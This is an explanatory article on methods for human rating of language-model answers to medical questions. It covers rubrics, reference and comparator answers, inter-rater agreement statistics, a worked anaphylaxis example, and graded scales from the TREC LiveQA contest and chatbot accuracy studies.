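# How human raters classify language-model answers to medical questions: answer met, improved but incomplete, or made worse

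## How people judge a model's answer to a medical question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Patients and clinicians now ask these programs medical questions, and researchers often have people grade the answers. These people, called raters, are usually clinicians and follow written instructions. The main part of the instructions is the rubric, which is the set of categories, scales or criteria that raters apply.

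Most of these studies are small. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 of them in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and found that most used no more than 20 raters and 100 answers. Among studies of decision support for clinicians, a high-risk use, the median was two raters and 22 answers.

### Why free text needs a reader

Multiple-choice questions don't need a human rater, because a short script can compare the model's choice with an answer key written in advance. Jin, a medical AI researcher, points out that real patients don't come with four options to choose from, and that a model can pick the right answer with flawed reasoning. Jin would keep such tests as an easy screen, much as medical students have to pass a licensing exam before they work in a clinic.

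Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 textbook cases, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The models picked the correct option on 96%, 95% and 94% of 500 multiple-choice questions, respectively. In their written answers, the main diagnosis fully matched the expected one in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the multiple-choice scores, because the multiple-choice questions covered more than diagnosis. Raters also found clearly unsafe or clearly guideline-breaking advice in 2, 4 and 5 of each model's 100 written answers, a problem that checking multiple-choice answers against a key cannot detect.

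A quick way to score free text is to count the words it shares with a reference answer, which experts wrote or approved as the standard. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the model's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from research on summaries, measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the model's answer. Neither measures meaning, so "give the antibiotic" and "do not give the antibiotic" count as similar because they share most of their words. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, list this failure to detect negation among the likely reasons why ROUGE correlated so weakly with human scores on biomedical answers from 2021 and 2022. The average correlation was about 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

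Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, tried something more revealing. They had three doctors' answers to each of a set of patients' questions about wounds. They took one doctor's answer out, treated it as if a machine had produced it, and scored it against the other two. In English the doctors' answers got a BLEU score of 0.047 out of 1, although experts accepted 97.5% of them. In Chinese the doctors got 0.23 on one version of ROUGE and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 0.50, while the experts' own scores ran the other way: 0.975 for the doctors and 0.66 for GPT-4o. (GPT-4o had three references to match and the doctors only two, which helps it a little, though probably not enough to double a score.)

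Word overlap has some value for comparing whole systems. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), three medical students judged every AI answer to a set of patients' questions about hospital stays. The researchers then ranked the systems by ROUGE, a word-overlap score, using clinicians' answers as the reference. This ranking matched the students' moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.44. Averaging over many answers presumably smooths out many of the score's errors on single answers, so a system's ranking doesn't establish whether any particular answer is safe.

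A high overlap score can also reflect content that the model's source material doesn't support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) split the content of doctors' discharge summaries into facts with identifiable support in the material the model received and facts without it. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE overlap scores correlated at 0.49 with reproducing the unsupported facts and at only 0.10 with recovering the supported ones.

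Researchers increasingly use language models as graders too. On the English questions that Yim and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had average correlations of 0.37 to 0.43 with the doctors' overall ratings, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE. The models' correlations are still modest, and researchers needed human ratings to measure them.

### The steps of a rating study

Ulutaş and Pekmezci used all 100 cases in a textbook of clinical pathology and laboratory medicine as their questions, so no one could select which cases to include. They acknowledge that the models may have seen the book during training and that textbook patients are tidier than real ones. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 questions for clinical decision support, a figure they took from the larger studies in their own review, not from a calculation of statistical power.

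To prepare the reference answers, two specialists independently reviewed the book's answers and, where applicable, compared them with current guidelines. The resulting template for each case set out the essential diagnosis, the minimum acceptable explanation, and the range of tests and treatments that counted as correct. A range is needed because two competent doctors may manage the same patient differently. The template was ready before formal scoring began, so nobody could adjust the standard to fit an answer they liked. Other teams build the reference differently. In *Reliability and readability of five AI chatbots for concussion health advice*, the researchers compiled it from a consensus statement, official guidelines and the literature.

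Once the models have answered, the researchers hide which system wrote each answer. Ulutaş and Pekmezci removed names and formatting that could identify the models, relabelled them as System A, B and C, and reshuffled the cases. A fixed label still lets a rater form an opinion of "System B" over the course of a hundred cases. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* avoids this by giving each answer its own random code. This masking is rarely complete. Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives documents from a search before it answers, and the concussion researchers acknowledge that the links in such answers could reveal which system wrote them. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 reported masking and 80 gave no information about it.

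Raters then need practice with the rubric. Ulutaş and Pekmezci's two raters scored ten cases together to settle what each point on the six-point scale meant. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two vascular surgeons reviewed borderline examples before they started, including generic safety disclaimers and incomplete advice about warning signs. It makes sense to discuss such examples early, because many scores could depend on whether raters treat "consult your doctor" as safety advice or as padding.

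Each rater then works alone. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models*, which covers bone cancer, the two specialists had not helped write the questions and did not communicate while scoring. This independence makes the second rating informative, because two people who confer can agree for reasons that have little to do with the rubric.

They will still disagree on some answers, and there are several ways to settle it:

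- Ulutaş and Pekmezci's raters discussed any gap of two points or more and any split over diagnosis or safety. A third expert decided whatever they could not resolve.
- In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, a third gastroenterologist saw both scores and set the final one outright.
- In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers averaged the two scores and called in a third rater for only 18 of 360 answers, although the first two had differed on 125.

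However raters settle their disagreements, the researchers have to calculate agreement from the original scores, as the pancreatitis team did, because the settled scores no longer show where raters differed. Tam and colleagues also recommend repeatedly revising the instructions and retraining the raters until agreement reaches a set level. This should produce cleaner data, but the final figure then measures agreement among people who practised until they agreed, and a new pair given the same instructions might agree less.

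### Reference, comparator or neither

A rater can judge whether an answer contains what a reference answer requires, and can also judge whether it is better than a comparator, which is another answer, such as an earlier draft, another model's answer or a clinician's. The two judgements can easily differ. In an example from *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), the preferred scan for suspected appendicitis in a child is ultrasound, because it spares the child radiation; without the detail about age, the expected answer would be a CT scan. If a model's first draft recommends only CT, and its second recommends CT but warns that radiation is a concern in children, the second draft is better but still fails the reference. The labels "answer met", "improved but not met" and "reduced and not met" record both judgements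 in a single mark.

Calling a model's answer "better" means little until the reader knows what it was compared with, because a careless draft is much easier to beat than a specialist's considered reply.

Many studies use neither. The raters in the varicose veins study saw only the question and the answer, and scored the answer on general quality scales. Raters in such studies have to rely on their own knowledge, including any gaps in it. However, a good answer can still get full marks even if the writer of a reference answer would never have thought of it.

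Some studies give raters reference answers but let them depart from these when their own judgement differs. Yim and colleagues did this with their English-language raters, who were all practising doctors. For the Chinese questions, they had a single rater with medical school training but no residency, and asked whether the answers were consistent with the references. This stricter criterion may partly explain why GPT-4o scored lower in Chinese.

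### Measuring whether raters agree

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two raters put in the same category. It is easy to calculate and interpret. In a guide to these statistics for health researchers, McHugh interprets it as the percentage of the data that is correct. That seems too generous, because two raters can make the same mistake, especially if they use the same faulty reference. Its better-known weakness is that it includes agreement that occurs by chance.

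Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for luck when raters sort answers into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

If two raters both mark 60 of 100 answers "met" and 20 "not met", and split on the other 20, ten each way, their observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater said "met" 70 times, so they would agree by chance on about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

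Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered categories, such as quality scores from 1 to 5, and gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so on a three-step scale, a disagreement between top and bottom counts four times as much as one between neighbouring categories.

Gwet's AC1 is used when answers are spread very unevenly across the categories, because kappa can then be very low even when raters agree on most answers. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, that estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters put in the first category, so it shrinks as the split becomes more uneven.

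Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows that kappa can be near zero even when raters almost always agree. In a table of 125 cases, both raters say "yes" to 118, they split on 7, and they never both say "no". They agree on 94.4% of the cases, but kappa is about −0.02 because two raters who say "yes" this often would agree on about 94.5% by chance. AC1 is about 0.94. Wongpakaran et al. (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, found the same pattern in real psychiatric diagnoses. For antisocial personality disorder, one pair of raters agreed on 89% of patients, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87.

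Judgements of medical answers can be this lopsided. In Ulutaş and Pekmezci's study, only 11 of 300 answers ended up with safety flags, so a few cases largely determine how well the raters appear to agree about safety. AC1 has the opposite fault, since two raters who ignored the answers and ticked "safe" at random 97% of the time would get an AC1 of about 0.94 and a kappa of 0. Both statistics are hard to interpret without the underlying table of counts.

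The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. If real differences between answers have a variance of 9.6 and rating error adds 12.8, the ICC is 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43.

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC, and the choice of form changes the result. A rater who always marks one point lower than a colleague reduces an ICC for absolute agreement but not one for consistency. An ICC for the average of several raters is generally higher than one for a single rater. For the same scores, the diagnostic reasoning study reports 0.986 for the average and 0.972 for a single rater. Koo and Li also warn that a low ICC may only mean that the answers differed little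 from one another.

Researchers label all these numbers with adjectives chosen by convention. On the scale usually attributed to Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses this scale but calls its categories arbitrary. McHugh, who credits the scale to Cohen, would place little confidence in any study with a kappa below 0.60, even if the kappa counts as "moderate" on that scale. Labels for the ICC also vary, and a value of 0.80 is "good" to Koo and Li but "excellent" by the cut-offs in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*.

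## Three labels: answer met, improved but not met, reduced and not met

An answer is "met" when it contains everything the reference answer requires. An answer that lacks something required is "improved but not met" if it is better than the comparator, and "reduced and not met" if it is worse. No published study seems to use these exact labels, though several use similar ones. The labels are a way of sorting other people's results rather than an established scale.

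The two questions behind the labels, one about the reference and one about the comparator, allow six outcomes, which three labels can't keep apart:

| | Better than the comparator | About the same | Worse than the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meets the reference** | Met | Met | Met, which hides the loss of quality |
| **Does not meet it** | Improved but not met | No label | Reduced and not met |

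None of the three labels covers an answer that fails and is neither better nor worse than the comparator. This outcome is probably common when a model revises its own draft, because models often return the draft unchanged.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar table, but for general-knowledge questions and with a model as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 25,870 questions from memory and then revised each answer using five Wikipedia passages. With one of the three search methods tested, revision changed 9.32% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.05% from right to wrong. About 44% were right both times and about 43% were wrong both times.

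They call the last group "unrecovered", which includes wrong answers that moved closer to the truth, stayed the same or moved further away. These differences hardly matter for a trivia question, where one wrong name is about as useless as another. But a medical answer several sentences long can get much better or worse while still failing, and the three labels are meant to record that change. For example, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, found that clinicians' ratings of a model's reasoning rose after training even on questions where its final answer stayed wrong.

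Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also explain why the average change in accuracy isn't enough. Two ways of revising answers could each raise accuracy by three points, one by correcting 3% of drafts and spoiling none, and the other by correcting 13% and spoiling 10%. Working out which drafts to leave alone would improve accuracy only with the second method.

The label "reduced and not met" has a similar weakness, because it covers both correct drafts that the model made incorrect and incorrect drafts that it made worse. In the first case, the patient would have had a correct answer if the model had stopped earlier. A study of revision should therefore also record whether each draft met the reference.

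### Asking the two questions separately

In *DERA*, Nair, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) asked physicians both questions about summaries of 50 online consultations. GPT-4 wrote a first summary of each consultation, discussed it with a second copy of itself that looked for errors, and wrote a final version. The physicians preferred the final version 90% of the time. They judged that it captured all the clinical information in 86% of cases, compared with 56% for the first version.

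So between 4% and 14% of the final summaries were better than the first version but still incomplete, which would make them "improved but not met". The published totals don't show which version the physicians preferred when the final one was incomplete, so a more exact figure isn't possible. Researchers who ask both questions need to publish the count for each combination of answers as well as the two totals.

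*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025) compared a model's answers to 50 real questions about radiotherapy with answers from three clinicians. The researchers rated 40 of the model's answers as acceptable or better, but only 27 were at least as good as the average clinician's answer. Of the 23 that were worse, at most 10 were unacceptable, so at least 13 were acceptable but still worse than the clinicians' average. If "acceptable" counts as meeting the standard, at least a quarter of the answers belong in the top right cell of the table, and the label "met" would not show that they were worse than the clinicians' average.

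In the same study, the result depended heavily on which clinician the model was compared with. The model's answer was at least as good as the best clinician's in 38% of cases, the average clinician's in 54%, and the weakest clinician's in 82%. Promoters and critics of the model could each cite an accurate figure that supports their view.

When an answer meets the reference, the three labels don't record how it compares with the other version, while other label sets omit this comparison when both versions fail. For *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), copies of the model Claude Opus 5.5, not people, compared Swedish translations of medical questions and answers before and after editing. They could choose "A better", "B better", "equal" or "both wrong". A rater who chooses "both wrong" can't also record that one version is much less wrong,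 so the results can miss an edit that fixes one of two errors.

### An example: the first treatment of anaphylaxis

Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway or make blood pressure collapse. Suppose someone asks a model what to do first for an adult who has eaten peanuts and now has hives, a hoarse voice and a wheeze. The main advice in Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) is to call for help early and inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle, with a second dose after five minutes if the problems persist. This guideline is still current. NICE's *Anaphylaxis* (2026), the national guideline on care after the emergency, uses it in new advice from May 2026 on how long to observe patients.

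The reference answer in this example therefore requires adrenaline into the thigh muscle and an emergency call. The comparator is an earlier answer that advises taking an antihistamine and seeing a doctor if the reaction gets worse. Resuscitation Council UK treats antihistamines as a third-line drug and advises against using them for airway, breathing or circulation problems, but the mistake is realistic. *Global trend of food‐induced anaphylaxis* cites registries in Canada and Israel in which 44% of patients received antihistamines before they reached hospital.

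Four possible answers from the model would get these labels:

| Answer | Advice | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inject adrenaline into the thigh muscle and call an ambulance | Met |
| B | Call an ambulance (no mention of adrenaline) | Improved but not met |
| C | Take an antihistamine and wait at home | Reduced and not met |
| D | The same as A, but with ten times the correct dose | None fits well |

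Answer B is better than the comparator because an ambulance crew can give adrenaline. The crew may still arrive too late, since fatal reactions to food typically stop a person's breathing after about 30 minutes, according to Resuscitation Council UK, and fatal insect stings cause collapse in 10 to 15 minutes. Answer C is worse than the comparator because it leaves out the advice to see a doctor, which was the comparator's only route to adrenaline.

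Even answer A is labelled "answer met" only because the reference is short. Resuscitation Council UK also warns that a patient who suddenly stands, walks or sits up can die within minutes. In ASCIA's *Acute Management of Anaphylaxis* (2024), a guideline for Australia and New Zealand, the instruction to lay the person flat comes before the injection. If the reference also required that instruction, the same answer would be labelled "improved but not met".

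The order of the steps could also cause problems, because Resuscitation Council UK lists the call for help first, while ASCIA puts the injection before the call for an ambulance. If the reference required one order, an answer that followed the other guideline would fail, so it is safer to require both steps in either order.

*K-QA* (2024), a set of real patients' questions, offers a way to settle what the reference requires before anyone rates an answer. Six physicians wrote the reference answers, and six other doctors, with some help from GPT-4, split them into 1,589 short statements, about eight per answer. The doctors then marked each statement "Must Have", if it was crucial to tell the patient, or "Nice to Have". "Met" can then mean that the answer contains every "Must Have" statement. The doctors may still disagree about what is crucial, but they can argue about it once, before they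 see the model's answers.

Answer D names the right drug and the right place to inject it, and it includes the emergency call. But it gives a dose of 5 mg, ten times the adult dose of 0.5 mg listed by OxSTaR, a medical simulation centre in Oxford. Resuscitation Council UK considers a single correct dose to be low-risk, but this doesn't apply to an overdose. *Optimizing Adrenaline Administration in Anaphylaxis* points out that adrenaline has a narrow therapeutic index, which means that the helpful dose is not far below the harmful one. Hospitals know that staff can make such errors, and Resuscitation Council UK advises them to keep the adrenaline for anaphylaxis in a separate pack from the more dilute kind for cardiac arrest.

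If the reference requires only "adrenaline into the thigh muscle", answer D counts as met. If it also gives the dose, answer D fails, and the rater has to decide whether a tenfold overdose is better or worse than an antihistamine. Doctors could reasonably disagree, because the patient may well die without adrenaline, but the overdose could damage the heart. Whichever label the rater chose, a reader who saw only the label wouldn't learn that the answer was dangerous.

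### Right answers with something wrong added

Some instructions make this problem worse by telling raters to overlook additions. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which used general-knowledge questions, counted a response as correct if it contained at least one of the reference answers. Annotators didn't have to check its other claims unless they were irrational. The rule is quick to apply, and two of the researchers who rated the same answers agreed, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.75 on two sets of questions.

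Under the same rule, raters would accept a medical answer that named a correct treatment and then made a false claim about its dose. The high agreement between raters would not reveal the error, because both would have skipped that claim.

Raters who do notice a defect also need somewhere to record it. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of nutrition questions in Indonesian, three experts scored 50 answers and could add notes. Answers with repeated text or stray formatting still averaged 4.2 to 4.4 on the three scales, compared with 1.5 to 1.75 for answers that were missing or cut off. The experts described the repetition and formatting problems in their notes but didn't treat them as clinical errors. The researchers blame the rubric, which seems fair.

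With a separate safety rating, raters could mark answer D as unsafe. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters scored diabetes advice from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality, then gave each answer a safety flag: 0 for no concern, 1 for a minor concern that someone should fix before clinical use, and 2 for unsafe or clearly contraindicated advice. Answer D would deserve a 2 whether or not it met the reference.

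A good answer can also lose quality without becoming dangerous. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), language models revised answers to professionals' work questions, using the professionals' own feedback. The weakest answers gained up to 4 points out of 10. Answers that started at 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, which the researchers attribute to needless restructuring that made them less specific.

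Some of that loss is probably regression to the mean. An answer that gets a 10 has often had a generous rater, so a second rating would tend to be lower even if the text hadn't changed. The rest of the loss is real, and it is the kind that the three labels miss. An answer that falls from 9 to about 7 could easily remain "met", because it is still close to the average first draft in that study, which the researchers considered better than adequate.

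### How one kappa can hide a disagreement

Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: improved | Rater 2: reduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: met** | 60 | 6 | 0 | 66 |
| **Rater 1: improved** | 4 | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| **Rater 1: reduced** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 64 | 22 | 14 | 100 |

The raters agree on 60 + 12 + 8 = 80 answers. Based on their totals, chance agreement is 0.66 × 0.64 + 0.22 × 0.22 + 0.12 × 0.14, or about 0.488. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488), or 0.61, which is just high enough to count as "substantial" on the usual scale.

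Most of that agreement concerns whether the answer is met. If "improved" and "reduced" are combined as "not met", the raters agree on 90 answers. Chance agreement is then 0.66 × 0.64 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.545, and kappa is 0.78.

Both raters call 30 answers "not met". They agree on whether the answer is better or worse than the comparator for only 20 of those 30 (0.667), and chance would give 0.507. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.32, which is only "fair" on the scale in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*. A study that reported only the 0.61 would not show this, even if it aimed to find out whether revision makes failed answers better or worse.

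The problem doesn't show in the totals either. Rater 1 labels 12 answers "reduced" and rater 2 labels 14, so both would report that the model made roughly one answer in eight worse. But they agree on only 8 of the 18 answers that at least one of them labeled "reduced".

Agreement looks even higher with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 0.80 because the raters never confuse "met" with "reduced" and the formula penalises disagreements between neighbouring categories only lightly. Weighted kappa also treats the labels as running in order from best to worst, which is doubtful because answer D is "met" under a loose reference yet may be worse than answers that fail.

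Real studies also tend to find higher agreement after merging categories. In *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024), three people graded rewritten maths problems as poor, good or excellent, with an average kappa of 0.65. Merging "good" and "excellent" raised it to 0.74. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long clinical answers, cut a five-point scale to three points partly for this reason.

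Merging labels can also lower kappa. In the invented table, merging "met" with "improved" leaves only the question of whether an answer is "reduced". The raters again agree on 90 answers, but kappa falls to 0.56 because few answers are "reduced" and chance agreement is high. It is sensible to report agreement both before and after merging, as *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) does for its four grades.

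The kappa of 0.32 is also very imprecise. With 30 answers, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.67, so the raters might agree no more often than chance or might agree fairly well. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 350 answers that both raters call "not met", or nearly 1,200 answers in all at the same rates. Most of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed were far smaller.

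It would be cheaper to ask raters both questions about every answer, including those that meet the reference. All 100 answers would then count towards the estimate of agreement on better or worse, which would narrow the interval by almost half if agreement were similar. Raters could also mark an answer as "about the same", or record that it meets the reference but is worse than the previous answer.

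## "Correct but incomplete": graded scales in a 2017 contest and in chatbot studies

Some rubrics have a grade for answers that are correct but incomplete. Raters can give this grade without comparing the answer to another, because they only have to judge what is missing. Such an answer counts as "not met", but the grade doesn't show whether it is better or worse than an earlier draft or a rival answer.

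### A contest from before chatbots

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of contests for search systems, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA* (Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues, 2017) describes the medical task added to TREC's LiveQA contest that year. The organisers picked 104 questions from the more than 10,000 health questions that the public sends to the US National Library of Medicine each year. One person with an allergy asked whether the drug Kapvay contains sulfites, sulfates or sulfa. Others asked several things at once, and a complete answer had to cover all of them.

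The systems mostly searched the web or collections of old questions and returned a passage. Yang, Yu and colleagues, who entered one of the systems, report in *CMU LiveMedQA at TREC 2017 LiveQA* (2017) that each answer was limited to 60 seconds and 1,000 characters. A thousand characters is roughly 160 words, so some answers to questions with several parts may have been incomplete for lack of space.

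The organisers collected reference answers from trusted sources, such as the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. The raters worked for NIST and were not medical experts, so they relied heavily on these references to judge whether an answer was complete. In one question, a person who had pricked a finger on a needle just used on an uncle with cancer asked if this was a problem. The reference answer explains that cancer doesn't spread between people in this way, but doesn't mention hepatitis or HIV, the usual worries after a needle injury. An answer could therefore leave them out and still get the top grade.

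The scale's four grades are "excellent", "good", "okay" and "bad" in NIST's notes on the data, but Yang and colleagues use "fair" instead of "okay". Two of the organisers defined each grade when they reused the scale in 2019. The table shows both wordings and the grades that NIST's *Live QA Track Medical Questions Task results* gives for the winning system, OAQA from Carnegie Mellon University.

| Grade | NIST's wording | Wording from 2019 | OAQA's answers |
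|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | Correct and complete | 10 |
| 3 | Good | Correct but incomplete | 17 |
| 2 | Okay | Incorrect but related | 13 |
| 1 | Bad | Incorrect | 59 |

The wording matters most for grade 2. "Okay" sounds like a pass, but "incorrect but related" is clearly a fail.

Each question in the contest had only one rater, so there is no figure for agreement between raters. In the 2019 study, pairs of raters gave the same grade to about 79% of answers. Agreement rose to 89% after the researchers merged the grades into "correct" and "incorrect".

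### Where to draw the pass line

OAQA answered 99 of the 102 scored questions. Of those 99 answers, 40% were rated okay or better, 27% good or better, and 10% excellent. The 40% includes 13 answers that count as incorrect under the 2019 wording.

A single pass mark can also hide large differences between systems. Three of the other entries each had 22 answers graded okay or better, but one had six excellent answers, another had one, and the third, built by Yang and colleagues, had none.

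The choice of cutoff can change which system looks better. The best entry from Philips Research answered only 63 questions. If unanswered questions are ignored, it beat OAQA at "okay or better" (43% to 40%) and "excellent" (11% to 10%) but lost at "good or better" (25% to 27%). Each gap amounts to fewer than two answers, so none of them is a good reason to prefer either system. If unanswered questions count as failures, OAQA wins at all three cutoffs.

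The pass rate for people's answers depends just as much on where the pass line is set. For the general contest a year earlier, Agichtein, Carmel and colleagues mixed in the best answers that Yahoo Answers users had written, without telling the raters (*Overview of the TREC 2016 LiveQA Track*, 2016). Of these, 86% were rated fair or better, 69% good or better, and 49% excellent. The best competing system, which had some live help from people, got 64%, 44% and 23%. The human answers were therefore about a third more likely to pass at the loosest line and about twice as likely at the strictest.

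The official ranking used average grades instead of a pass line, after subtracting one from each grade so that a bad answer scored 0 and an excellent one 3. But averages also depend on hidden choices. OAQA's average is 0.778 in NIST's results and 0.637 in the overview by Ben Abacha and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the three unanswered questions. The rest seems to come from unintelligible answers, which had a special grade of −2. All eight averages in the overview fit exactly if the organisers also subtracted one from that grade, so that each unintelligible answer scored −3.

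If so, one unreadable answer cancelled out one excellent answer, while a system lost no points for returning nothing or a readable but wrong answer. The penalty may have been an unintended result of how the scores were calculated, since an unreadable answer had scored 0 the year before. Without the penalty, two entries from East China Normal University would have tied. Their official scores were 0.402 and 0.255.

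### The four grades in chatbot studies

A similar scale appeared soon after the release of ChatGPT, apparently first in *Assessing the performance of ChatGPT in answering questions regarding cirrhosis* (Yeo, Samaan and colleagues, 2023). Its grades were "comprehensive", "correct but inadequate", "mixed with correct and incorrect/outdated data" and "completely incorrect". Two liver specialists graded answers from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to 91 questions about cirrhosis and 73 about liver cancer, and a third settled disagreements. The questions came from medical institutions and patient support groups on Facebook.

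Of ChatGPT's 91 answers about cirrhosis, 79.1% were correct, but only 47.3% were comprehensive. None was completely incorrect. For liver cancer, 74.0% were correct and 41.1% were comprehensive. By the paper's own percentages, most of the correct answers were comprehensive (43 of 72 on cirrhosis and 30 of 54 on liver cancer), although the paper concludes that most were inadequate.

The two specialists often disagreed, both about how much detail an answer needed and about whether it contained an error. For 19% of the cirrhosis questions, one graded the answer as free of errors (the top two grades) and the other as containing one (the bottom two). Yeo and colleagues don't report a kappa. If each specialist called about 79% of the answers correct, the same share as in the final grades, chance agreement would be about 0.67 and kappa about 0.43.

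An Arabic version of the test shows why it helps to report both percentages. *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology*, a review, lists a 2023 study by Samaan and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered 91 cirrhosis questions in Arabic. It got 72.5% of them right, about seven points below the English result, but only 24.2% of the answers were comprehensive, about half the English share. The two studies may differ in more than language, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures would probably conclude that the Arabic answers were nearly as good as the English ones.

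*Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses to patient-based questions in Ophthalmology* reserves its top grade, "comprehensive", for answers to which an eye specialist could add nothing if a patient asked the question. Specialists can nearly always add something, so a strict rater might never give the top grade. The next grade down is for answers to which the specialist would add "more important information", so it is not entirely clear how to grade an answer that lacks only minor details.

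Medical librarians used a more exact method in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*. They first agreed on the critical elements of each reference answer, and raters then counted how many were missing from the model's answer. An answer was correct if it had all of the elements, partially correct if it had some, and incorrect if it had none. The librarians avoided phrases such as "mostly correct" because raters interpret them differently. However, a count of missing elements doesn't include any false statements that the model added.

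### The bone cancer study

*Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models*, published in December 2025, used the four grades but replaced "inadequate" with "incomplete". The researchers wrote 52 questions based on an April 2025 American guideline: 15 on bone cancer in general, 19 on Ewing sarcoma and 18 on osteosarcoma. In September 2025 they asked DeepSeek V3.1, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 each question twice. Two specialists graded the answers without knowing which model or round they came from.

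The published percentages for each round fit 104 ratings rather than 52 answers, so they seem to pool the two specialists' grades without settling disagreements. Adding the two rounds together gives 208 ratings per model:

| Grade | DeepSeek V3.1 | ChatGPT 5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 179 (86.1%) | 186 (89.4%) | 191 (91.8%) |
| Correct but incomplete | 15 (7.2%) | 10 (4.8%) | 10 (4.8%) |
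| Mixed correct and incorrect or outdated | 5 (2.4%) | 7 (3.4%) | 3 (1.4%) |
| Completely incorrect | 9 (4.3%) | 5 (2.4%) | 4 (1.9%) |

The averages were 3.75, 3.81 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (comprehensive). (The abstract misprints Grok's as 0.87.) Neither the differences between these averages nor those between rounds were statistically significant.

In this study, accepting incomplete answers raises the models' success rates by only five to seven points, compared with more than 30 points in Yeo and colleagues' study. The models were almost three years newer, which must explain some of the difference. The questions were also different. One asks for the most common primary bone cancer in adults, and it is hard to give an incomplete answer when one word is enough. DeepSeek's answers averaged 547 words and Grok's 194, but the longer answers didn't do noticeably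 better.

The researchers report only one significant difference between models in detail. On the Ewing sarcoma questions, ChatGPT averaged a perfect 4 and DeepSeek 3.84. DeepSeek's average and standard deviation are possible only with 72 ratings of "comprehensive" and four of "completely incorrect". Two specialists would produce those four ratings if they both graded the same answer "completely incorrect" in both rounds.

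The answer was almost certainly the one the researchers discuss, about whether chemotherapy alone is enough after surgery that removed a Ewing sarcoma with clear margins. According to the researchers, chemotherapy alone is enough under the guideline, but DeepSeek answered that it wasn't. So the finding that ChatGPT is better on Ewing sarcoma seems to rest on a single question, which the statistical test counted four times.

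All three models also got a question about periosteal osteosarcoma wrong. They gave the tibia as the most common site, but the guideline lists the femur first and the tibia second. This error could account for all four of Grok's "completely incorrect" ratings, so the grade may mean only that Grok named the second most common site instead of the first.

The specialists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.807. The researchers call this plain Cohen's kappa in one place but say elsewhere that they used quadratic weights, which would raise the figure if most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The weights also assume that the four grades are in the right order and equally spaced.

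### Is an error worse than an omission?

That assumption is doubtful for the two middle grades. An incomplete answer is true but leaves out something the patient needs. A mixed answer contains something false, whether or not it also leaves something out. The scale ranks every incomplete answer above every mixed one.

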